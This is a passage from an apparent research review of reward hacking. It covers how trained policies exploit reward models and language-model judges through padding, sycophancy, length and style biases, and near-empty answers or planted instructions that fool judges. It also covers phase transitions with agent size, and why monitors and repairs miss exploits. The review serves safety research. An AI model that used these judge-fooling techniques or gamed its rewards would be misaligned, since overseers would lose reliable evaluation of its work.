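The panel can also miss exploits, because a credit counts as incorrect only if all three judges reject it. An exploit that fools even one judge goes uncounted. Mahmoud and colleagues chose this rule to get a cautious estimate of how often exploitation happens, and they acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the verifiers. The rule is less suited to counting kinds of exploit. A stronger policy is more likely to fool a strong judge, so the method is least sensitive to the exploits that the growth argument predicts.

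At least one exploit in these experiments falls outside the three modes because it doesn't require the verifier to make a mistake. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric and judges without it each had a clear majority on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the majority with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while the majority without it preferred the untrained one.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only about 9% rewarded the absence of errors and other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The evidence is correlational, but it fits a policy that has learned to include as much as possible. That would still be padding, so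 it would be another mode of exploitation within a familiar family.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns policy size. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They reported only the rate for these two policies, not the mix of modes. The finding that the mix stays the same holds across training time, domain and verifier strength, but nobody has shown it for policies of different capability. All three policies also came from one model family, and each configuration was run only once.

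### The same biases in different reward models

For reward models, the evidence comes mostly from tests for particular biases. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for five biases and found every bias in every model. Three of the models came from Skywork, an openly available series, and shared a training method but had different base models. Another came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The researchers then tried to remove the biases by deleting directions from the models' internal activations.

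| Bias | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Making the correct answer wordier raised the older model's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.7% and lowered that of the other four by 7.5 to 25 points | The gap nearly disappeared in the older model and shrank in the others, though not significantly in one |
| Uncertainty | Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points | Every model's accuracy with and without hedging was within 4 points |
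| Position | Accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list | The effect shrank in some models and hardly changed in others |
| Sycophancy | Models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases where they would otherwise have chosen the right one | Agreement with wrong answers could not be reduced without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems |
| Style of particular language models | Rewards correlated with resemblance to individual models' writing, by up to 0.37 | Removing one direction did not reliably remove the signal |

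A simple correction for sycophancy can badly backfire. On grade-school mathematics, the correction raised the rate at which the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. When the model's own choice was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, the correction lowered the acceptance rate from 96.3% to 27.6%.

These results also show that exploits in the same family can have different causes. In the AllenAI model, a simple classifier separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), and removing one direction reduced its accuracy to chance (AUC 0.509). Removing one direction in the smallest Skywork model still left an AUC of 0.770, so that model stores information about length in more than one way. For sycophancy, no single direction cleanly separated helpful agreement from harmful agreement in any of the models. A developer might therefore need several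 fixes for what most lists count as one exploit.

The same bias can also favor opposite things in different judges. The older model favored the last option in a list, and the other four favored the first. All five models gave somewhat higher rewards to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's, but resemblance to Llama 2's text raised rewards from the older model and lowered them from the Skywork models. A policy trained against one of these judges would learn habits that another penalizes. Judges may be sensitive to a short, stable list of features even though the exploits differ from judge to judge.

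But Fein and colleagues chose which biases to look for, so their results are evidence that known biases persist, and much weaker evidence that there are few others. They say nobody had previously described two of the five biases, position bias and sensitivity to particular models' styles, in reward models. Automated searches have since found biases missing from earlier lists. The researchers never trained a policy against the five reward models, but they tested the length correction with best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems. It nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward and raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

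### Where shared biases come from

One possible source of these exploits is the human preference data that reward models learn from. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared models' preferences with people's on 100 pairs of responses for each feature.

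Four reward models trained on the same Skywork dataset disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

In 2,500 examples from the training data, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. These imbalances are modest, and annotators may often have preferred such responses for other reasons. On the rewritten pairs, where those other reasons were mostly absent, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The reward models seem to have learned strong preferences from weak regularities in the data.

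This supports the assumption that judges' faults come from a few regularities in their training data, but the explanation is incomplete. All four models learned from the same data, so the researchers couldn't compare them with models whose data lacked the imbalances. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders, and these chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These graders may have learned this from other preference data with similar imbalances, or from something else.

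Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward models' biases by adding training pairs in which the worse response exaggerated one of the features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, and the extra training pushed them too far against both. The improvements don't prove that preference data caused the original biases, since new examples might suppress a bias whatever its origin.

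Pretraining is another possible source. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

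Earlier work by the same group found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the developer's Llama-based model, trained on the same preference data, favored variations of "Freedom". The ten models followed this pattern across 54 versions of such questions. When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher.

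Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to words, even in versions with no instruction or preference training. They also compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of many sizes. In every pair, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. When they trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

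The experiments show that a judge can have leanings that no annotator gave it, although preferring "Freedom" to "Love" isn't an exploit, because neither answer is wrong. Judges built on the same base model may therefore share exploits even if their developers used different preference data. Judges built on different base models differ for the same reason, so a list of exploits compiled from Llama and Gemma judges may not cover a judge built on another model.

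The five models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of two sources of bias, the base model and the preference training. The AllenAI model and one of the Skywork models both started from Llama 3.1 8B. Yet wordiness lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points and the Skywork model's by only 7.5, and the AllenAI model endorsed users' wrong answers in 58% of cases, compared with 31% for the Skywork model. The three Skywork models, which had different bases but the same preference training, were closer together. Wordiness lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 14 points, and they endorsed wrong answers in 24% to 43% of cases. For these two biases, preference training seems to matter more than the base model, though five models are too few to be sure.

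### Whether the judge's defect determines the exploit

If a judge's defects determine how policies exploit it, a judge with few defects will have few kinds of exploit, however strong the optimizer is. Testing this requires a judge with a known defect and an exact measure of the true reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting with both in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*.

Their task concerns software rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each situation has ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can check all of them and determine exactly which features a decision depends on. The policy's job is to explain a decision by citing the relevant features. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the true reward is

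F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of cited features that are relevant and R is the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites.

The researchers made seven imperfect judges. Six were programs, each with a deliberate defect, and the seventh used a language model to identify the cited features. One program checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Another measured only R and ignored P.

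Suppose three of the ten features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three has P = 1 and R = 1, so its true reward is 1. One that cites eight features, including those three, has P = 3/8 and R = 1, so its true reward is about 0.55. Both defective judges give each explanation full marks. Anyone who reads the judges' definitions can see that citing extra features doesn't lower the score and makes it less likely that a necessary one is missing.

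The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learned to do this. In two runs against the sufficiency judge, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 and 0.639, whereas training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871 on average. Against the judge that measured only R, citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4 and the true reward fell to 0.692. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted the extra citations under the sufficiency judge before running the experiment. So the two judges had the same gap despite their different formulas, and the policy exploited both by citing more features.

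The other defects didn't lead to a new exploit. One judge checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every response did, so all the responses in a group usually earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the citations slowed learning or reversed it. Judges that relied on slightly outdated rules, or couldn't distinguish some similar features, did little harm because they still ranked most explanations correctly.

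The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more runs with different software, varying the model and the training settings. The policy cited more features in every run. Its true reward was always lower than with the exact judge, by more than two standard errors in seven runs. The reduction was much smaller than in the original experiment (0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218), and the researchers couldn't explain why.

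Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, showed no clear damage when it started with a true reward of 0.672, but showed clear damage when more preparatory training had raised its starting reward to 0.764. Greater competence made the policy more susceptible to the same exploit but did not lead it to a different one.

This is good evidence that a defect can determine the exploit, but the policy had few other exploits to find in this setting. The programs scored only the cited features, the stated decision and the length, so flattery or invented evidence couldn't have affected the score. A learned judge can respond to anything in the text, and nobody has a complete description of its defects. The language model in this study was used for a narrow task, and in the single run that used it, the policy reached a true reward of 0.865 without exploiting it. None of the policies had more than 4 billion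 parameters.

The rubric experiments are a less artificial example of the same relationship. Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion led to policies that include more. Here too, one could have predicted the exploit from the reward, although the researchers examined the reward only after seeing the policy's behaviour.

### Repairing a reward model until the attack fails

If a judge has only a few exploitable defects, repeated repairs should eventually remove them all. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried such repairs in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using a method called Adv-RM. They trained a policy to find poor responses that a reward model scored highly, then retrained the reward model to score those responses lower. After two rounds, their own attack stopped working.

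If the growth argument is right, we shouldn't see a judge with no exploits left after a couple of repairs. But an attack can fail either because no exploits remain or because the attacking policy keeps trying the kinds of response that the reward model has learned to reject. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that a search starting from one policy can miss weaknesses that a policy with different tendencies would exploit.

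A better test would attack the repaired reward model in ways its developers hadn't, for example with a larger policy, a different search method or human testers. It would also have to confirm that the reward model still gives good responses high scores. If several such attacks found nothing new, that would be strong evidence that the reward model had only a few kinds of weakness. The original attack's failure after two rounds mainly shows how much training it took to defeat it.

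## Sudden changes of strategy as agents become more capable

Most of the evidence that exploits fall into a few families comes from policies of similar capability, so it can't show what happens when capability changes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of very different sizes on the same flawed rewards. In several cases, the larger agents adopted a strategy that the smaller ones had not, and the true reward dropped sharply. They called these shifts *phase transitions*.

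### Four simulations and nine flawed rewards

The agents were neural networks that each learned a single task, not language models. They worked in four simulations:

- *Traffic*: the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. One highway has an on-ramp, and another narrows from four lanes to one.
- *COVID-19*: each day, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
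- *Riverraid*: the agent plays an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.
- *Blood glucose*: every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards with three types of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy has the right goals but gives one too much or too little weight. A proxy with an *ontological* flaw uses a different measure for the same idea, such as speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a *scope* flaw measures the right thing in only part of the system.

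| Simulation | Type of flaw | The flaw | Loss of true reward | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighted | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighted | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighted | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
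| COVID-19 | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighted | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Ontological | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a loss of true reward, and four of those five showed a phase transition. Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused such a loss, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to say which type of flaw is worst.

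To vary the agents' strength, Pan and colleagues mainly changed the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. They also tried three other measures of strength, each in one simulation:

- In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer with the proxy that undervalues smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell.
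- In traffic, they let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, and the true reward fell.
- In the COVID-19 simulation, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information. The proxy reward was again similar, and the true reward was slightly lower.

The Riverraid proxy had done no harm when only network size varied. A flaw that seems harmless as agents get stronger in one way can therefore still matter when they get stronger in another.

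### The car that stops on the ramp

The clearest phase transition occurred on the highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy rewarded a high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving car into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to make room for it, but it also made the average commute much longer, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

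Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, each with 1,000 meters to go. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 drive at 20 meters per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the other 18 can drive at 25 meters per second and arrive after 40 seconds. The average speed across all 20 cars rises from 20 to 22.5 meters per second. But if the two stopped cars take ten minutes to arrive, the average commute rises from 50 seconds to 96. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, but it adds to the average commute for as long as it waits.

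Stopping a car takes no skill, so the smaller networks could probably have done it. The experiments don't establish why only the larger ones did. A small network may be unable to learn when stopping increases its reward, or it may learn merging first and then keep doing it. In the second case, enough training runs with small networks might have produced the same exploit.

### Cases with a less obvious change

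In the *COVID-19* case, the proxy covered public health and the economy but not political cost. The larger model tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward was lower because strict rules are unpopular when the public sees few signs of infection. This is weaker evidence of a new kind of exploit than the traffic case, because both models used the same measures and the larger one used them sooner. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger model's policy.

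In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger models did not exploit this proxy. They steered better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and true rewards rose together. But some agents found a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while time runs on, which let them survive without shooting or playing the game.

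In the *glucose* case, the true reward fell without any sudden change of strategy. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward penalized the expected cost of treatment. Larger models gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger models' treatment still cost more overall. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on whether the patient would rather save money or lower the risk.

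### What the weaker agents failed to reveal

The traffic case shows that a weak agent's behaviour does not always predict a strong agent's exploit. With the smaller networks, the cars merged, and nothing suggested that a larger network would leave one on the ramp.

Comparing the proxy reward with the true reward would usually not have given a warning either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between them over 30 simulated episodes, early in training and again when the agent's proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually positive at both points, even where the agent later exploited the proxy. Only the speed proxy on the highway with the on-ramp had a negative correlation.

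They also tested simple detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. For the speed proxy, two of the three reported detectors did little better than chance (AUC 0.527 and 0.554), and the third reached 0.714. Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks. So a change that is obvious to a person watching the road can be hard to detect by comparing actions statistically. These figures are rough, since each task had only 10 to 23 agents.

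These results don't show that the number of exploits keeps growing. Each of the four proxies with a phase transition gave one new strategy, and the researchers didn't repair the reward and then train a still larger agent to see whether it would find another. The stopped car could count as qualitatively new, since the smaller agents had no exploit to repair and their typical behaviour gave no hint of this one. But it would be the first exploit found for that proxy, and there may well be no others.

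The researchers also wrote the proxies as formulas instead of using learned judges. Anyone who reads the formula for average speed can work out that holding back a few cars might raise the average. Ways to exploit a learned judge should be harder to foresee, and the judge may have many defects at once, whereas each of these proxies had one deliberate flaw.

### Are the transitions really sudden?

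The choice of measure can make a gradual change in behaviour look sudden on a graph. Suppose that each larger network drives the ramp car a little more slowly, at 20, 15, 10, 5 and finally 1 meter per second. The speed falls in nearly equal steps, but the time needed to cover 1,000 meters rises from 50 seconds to 67, 100, 200 and then 1,000. A graph of commuting time would show a sudden jump at the last network.

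Testing too few sizes can also make a gradual change look sudden. If researchers test only a network with 1,000 parameters and one with 100,000, they can't tell whether the behaviour changed suddenly or gradually between those sizes. For the detector tests, one of the researchers labelled each agent as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. So some agents' performance may have fallen between the two remaining groups.

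The main reply to both objections is that the agents' behaviour changed as well as their score. Pan and colleagues examined what the agents did on either side of the drop. The car joins the traffic on one side and stays on the ramp on the other, and this difference doesn't depend on how performance is measured. The comparison is good evidence that small and large networks ended up with different strategies, but not that the switch was abrupt. A network of intermediate size might sometimes merge and sometimes stop. A gradual change is even easier to imagine in the COVID-19 case, because the date on which an agent tightens the rules can move earlier one day at a time.

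New kinds of exploit can appear whether the change is sudden or gradual. Even if intermediate networks sometimes stop the car, the largest ones still have an exploit that the smallest ones lacked. A gradual change would only make the exploit easier to foresee, and only for a developer who tests the intermediate sizes instead of moving straight to a model ten times as large.

### Sudden onsets against a language model judge

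A policy trained against a language model judge can also change its behaviour within a few steps while its size stays the same. The researchers behind *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured such changes in their experiments with added bonuses. They used a system called CHERRL, in which the policy earns

proxy reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b.

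Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Because the system records the two parts separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to gain reward from the bonus.

The researchers defined the *onset* of exploitation as the first step at which two signals both pass their thresholds. One is the average gap between the proxy reward and the rubric score. The feature adds 0.5 to a response's reward, so a gap of 0.08 means that about 16% of all responses have it. The other is the share of responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 that have the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from a gap of 0.08 with a share of 15% to a gap of 0.12 with a share of 30%, and took the step that came up most often as the onset. If the loosest and strictest thresholds give nearly the same step, the exploit spread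 abruptly.

| Questions | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Steps from loosest to strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Favored words | 91 | 4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 6 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 11 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 478 | 14 |
| Instruction-following | Favored words | 116 | 46 |
| Instruction-following | Output format | 301 | 142 |

On medical questions, self-praise first met the loosest thresholds at step 460 and the strictest six steps later. A developer who checked the outputs every 50 steps would have seen what looked like a sudden change of strategy. The policy's score on a medical benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without the bonus for self-praise, but fell to 36.1 after training with it.

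But the policy hadn't discovered a new kind of exploit. The researchers had built the weakness into the judge before training, and the policy could already write self-praise on request.

A strategy can seem to appear suddenly just because its growth compounds. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains self-praise and that each training step raises the odds by 10%. After 42 steps, about 5% of responses contain it, and after another 42, about 75% do. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but nearly all the visible change comes in the second half.

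Real runs show signs of the same process. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the first patterns to spread earned rewards 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as expected from their initial exposure, because training kept making them more common. In a separate check, they built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked a filled box. This weakness existed from the first step, but exploitation began only at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned the reward.

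The timing can also depend on how much reward the exploit earns. With a bonus of 0.3 for favored words on medical questions, the onset came at step 133, compared with step 91 for a bonus of 0.5 and step 70 for a bonus of 1.0. The output format spread at about the same speed with all three bonuses, its share taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

### Telling a sudden onset from a new kind of exploit

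A steep curve doesn't show that an exploit is a new kind, since it doesn't show what weaker policies did or which repairs would work. A new kind of exploit could also spread slowly, as the output format did, if it was hard for the policy to produce.

Even the traffic case isn't clearly a new strategy. Pan and colleagues describe what the smaller networks typically did, not how often they stopped the car. If the smaller networks sometimes stopped it, the larger ones may only have done so more often.

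Strategies can also change suddenly when neither the policy's size nor the judge's weaknesses have changed, as in the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that patching an incomplete reward can make a policy jump to a more sophisticated way of cheating. A developer who sees a new strategy would therefore have to rule out such causes before attributing it to greater capability.

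Monitoring can fail even when the exploit is familiar. In CHERRL, monitors that read samples from 16 evenly spaced training steps and judged each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs with exploitation. A detection agent that could choose which steps to read and compare early responses with late ones raised an alarm in all six. A friendly closing phrase, for example, looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when nearly every response starts to include one.

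### Policies of different sizes against the same judge

All the CHERRL runs used a policy of one size, so they can't show whether a larger policy would find other exploits. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, compared Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems. The judges were ordinary language models that were given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right. Wang then examined the wrong answers that the judges accepted.

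The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judges can't be the only reason it didn't improve.

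Both policies fooled the judges with fluent, confident solutions that contained an ordinary mistake. In one solution, the policy worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. For the four judges that graded both policies, the study classified 80 accepted answers from each policy by their first error. The smaller policy had 44 answers with a wrong plan, 21 with an arithmetic mistake and 13 that misread the problem. The larger one had 46, 18 and 7. Most of the remaining answers were correct or defensible. An AI model assigned these categories, and they describe mathematical mistakes rather than ways of influencing a judge. Still, the larger policy showed no sign of a different strategy, and neither policy got answers accepted by padding them or writing meaningless strings.

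The clearest change was in format. With one Llama judge, some policies stopped marking the final answer the way their training examples did and switched to a phrase common in Llama's own answers. This happened in both runs with the larger policy and, later in training, in two of the four runs with the smaller one. If the switch was an exploit at all, policies of both sizes could find it.

The same experiments show how much an apparent effect of capability can depend on the measure. Wang calculated a "fooled fraction", which is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible:

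h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. With the strongest Qwen judge, the larger policy reached h = 0.5 after about 90 steps and the smaller one after about 190, which looks like a large effect of size. But they reached h = 0.3 after about 45 and 49 steps. The difference at 0.5 arose largely because the fooled fraction levelled off just below that value, so small fluctuations decided when a run crossed it. With a weaker judge, the larger policy was slightly slower to reach 0.3.

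The main limitation is that one policy was only three times as large as the other, and Wang acknowledges that comparing two sizes can't rule out a threshold. Gao and colleagues' 2022 comparison had the same limitation. They also noted that some of their company's other internal findings contradicted the result that larger policies don't overoptimize more.

Studies with more policies have mostly measured how much damage optimization does. Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes, but they mainly measured the stories' quality ratings, which can fall for many reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion that graded without reasoning first. All the policies were severely exploiting their judges by the end, and larger judges mostly delayed this. The policies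 came from three model series, so size wasn't the only difference between them. For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer a general effect of scale from the rates at which different models use exploits.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a much wider range of model sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used a lie detector to decide which training examples needed careful labelling. When the detector caught 99% of deceptive responses, the share of undetected deception in the trained policies' answers fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. But they built each reward model from the same model as the policy, so the judge grew along with the optimizer. A fair test of whether larger policies find new kinds of exploit would have to keep the judge fixed across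 a similarly wide range.

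## Exploits discovered after the known ones were listed or repaired

Until someone trains policies of many sizes against one unchanged judge, the best evidence available is the history of discoveries. Researchers have listed the exploits they knew about, sometimes repaired them, and then found others. This history would support the view that exploits multiply as optimizers get stronger if the later exploits differed in kind from the earlier ones and only strong optimizers could have found them.

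### The order of discovery

The first exploit was length. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained in 2022 wrote very long answers, and over the next two years several groups documented judges' preference for length. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) classify the studies of length, and those of sycophancy from 2023 on, as manual, meaning that people built the examples themselves.

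In 2024, researchers turned to text that interferes with the judge's instructions. One group's attack, which Al Masoud and colleagues include in their review, planted instructions for the judge. Another group wrote text that disrupted the template in which a judge receives its input, so that a model could score well without attempting the task. A third used an automated search to find phrases that raised the scores of poor responses.

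| Exploit | Published | Found by | Already on a list? | Needed a strong optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 2022–2025 | Policies in training (length) and researchers | Length began the list, and formatting is a kind of style | No |
| Sycophancy | 2023 | Researchers | No | No |
| Planted instructions and verdicts | 2024 | Researchers, sometimes with an automated search | No | No |
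| Near-empty answers | 2025 | A small policy in training | Partly, since nonsense had fooled judges before | No |
| Extra spaces and invented quotations | 2026 | A language model that proposed and tested biases | Extra spaces no, invented facts yes | No, the search trained no policy |
| Gibberish | 2026 | Small policies trained for the purpose | Partly, for the same reason as near-empty answers | It needed optimization, but not a large policy |

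These are publication dates, so their order shows when people looked for each exploit, not when it began to work. For example, anyone could have submitted a blank answer to the first language model judge.

### Near-empty answers

When a training run went wrong, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered that near-empty answers could fool the judge. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same series as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and a correct reference answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched the reference.

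During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were a single short phrase announcing reasoning that never followed. Nearly all the others were similar. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. This is apparently the run that Gupta and Joshi describe in their synthesis.

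Phrases like these often begin an ordinary solution, so the policy only had to stop after the opening to exploit a judge ten times its size.

Zhao and colleagues then chose ten near-empty answers and tested them on 12 judges with five sets of questions. Four of the answers were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were short openings, including translations of one into three languages.

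| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a specialized checker | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialized checker | 1.1% | 11.5% |
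| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The average can be misleading, because a policy needs only one answer that fools the judge. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten answers nearly every time, but it accepted one of them on 87% of the questions from a mathematics competition.

The researchers also easily found variations on the known phrases. They tested six, and GPT-4o accepted them on an average of 5% to 26% of questions, depending on the set. These variations don't form a new class of exploit, because anyone who had seen the original phrases could have predicted them.

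### A weakness that grew with the judge

Larger judges were not consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 series, the model with half a billion parameters accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but it was nearly useless for judging ordinary responses. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 to 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. If so, hiding the question should help, because the judge would have nothing to solve. Hiding it lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. The explanation is therefore at best incomplete.

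Making a judge more capable can therefore give it a serious new weakness, even if the policies trained against it stay the same. This complicates any argument from the history of discoveries, because some exploits may have appeared due to developers switching to new judges rather than using stronger optimizers.

Having the judges reason more did not reliably fix the problem either. The researchers asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. On one general set of questions, this lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate from 51.4% to 5.3%. But on grade-school mathematics, it raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

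### A repair that generalized, and what got past it

Additional training was the repair that worked. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work and added 20,000 examples, each only the first sentence of a solution, all labeled as wrong. They made sure none of the ten test answers appeared among the added examples, then trained two judges on the combined data. The smaller one, Master-RM-7B, accepted the test answers 0.1% of the time on average, and the larger one 0.8%.

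The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o also scored 0.90, and Multi-sub RM, which was trained on only the original 160,000 responses, scored 0.91.

This result supports the view that the ways of exploiting AI judges stay few. The examples added to repair the judges were all opening sentences, but the repaired judges also rejected blanks and punctuation marks. All ten near-empty answers therefore count as one class under the same-repair rule.

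The added examples account for only part of the improvement, though. Multi-sub RM already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose model it started from. The two judges used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference, but general training in grading seems to have removed most of the weakness before the targeted repair.

The repair was also incomplete. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later assembled other short texts in *AdvJudge-Zero*. At least one of these fooled the repaired judge on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the set, but none worked when added to a wrong solution. A repair can therefore stop every known example of a class of exploits and still miss others. These texts don't establish a new class, because a developer who had seen the first ten answers could have expected other short texts to work.

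### Using a language model to search for biases

Developers can also search for exploits before they train a policy. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and test possible biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model then ranked first on RewardBench 2.

To test a feature A, such as an apology or a bulleted list, they made pairs of responses to the same prompt. A language model rewrote each response so that one version had the feature, the other lacked it, and as little else as possible differed. They then calculated two quantities:

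R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

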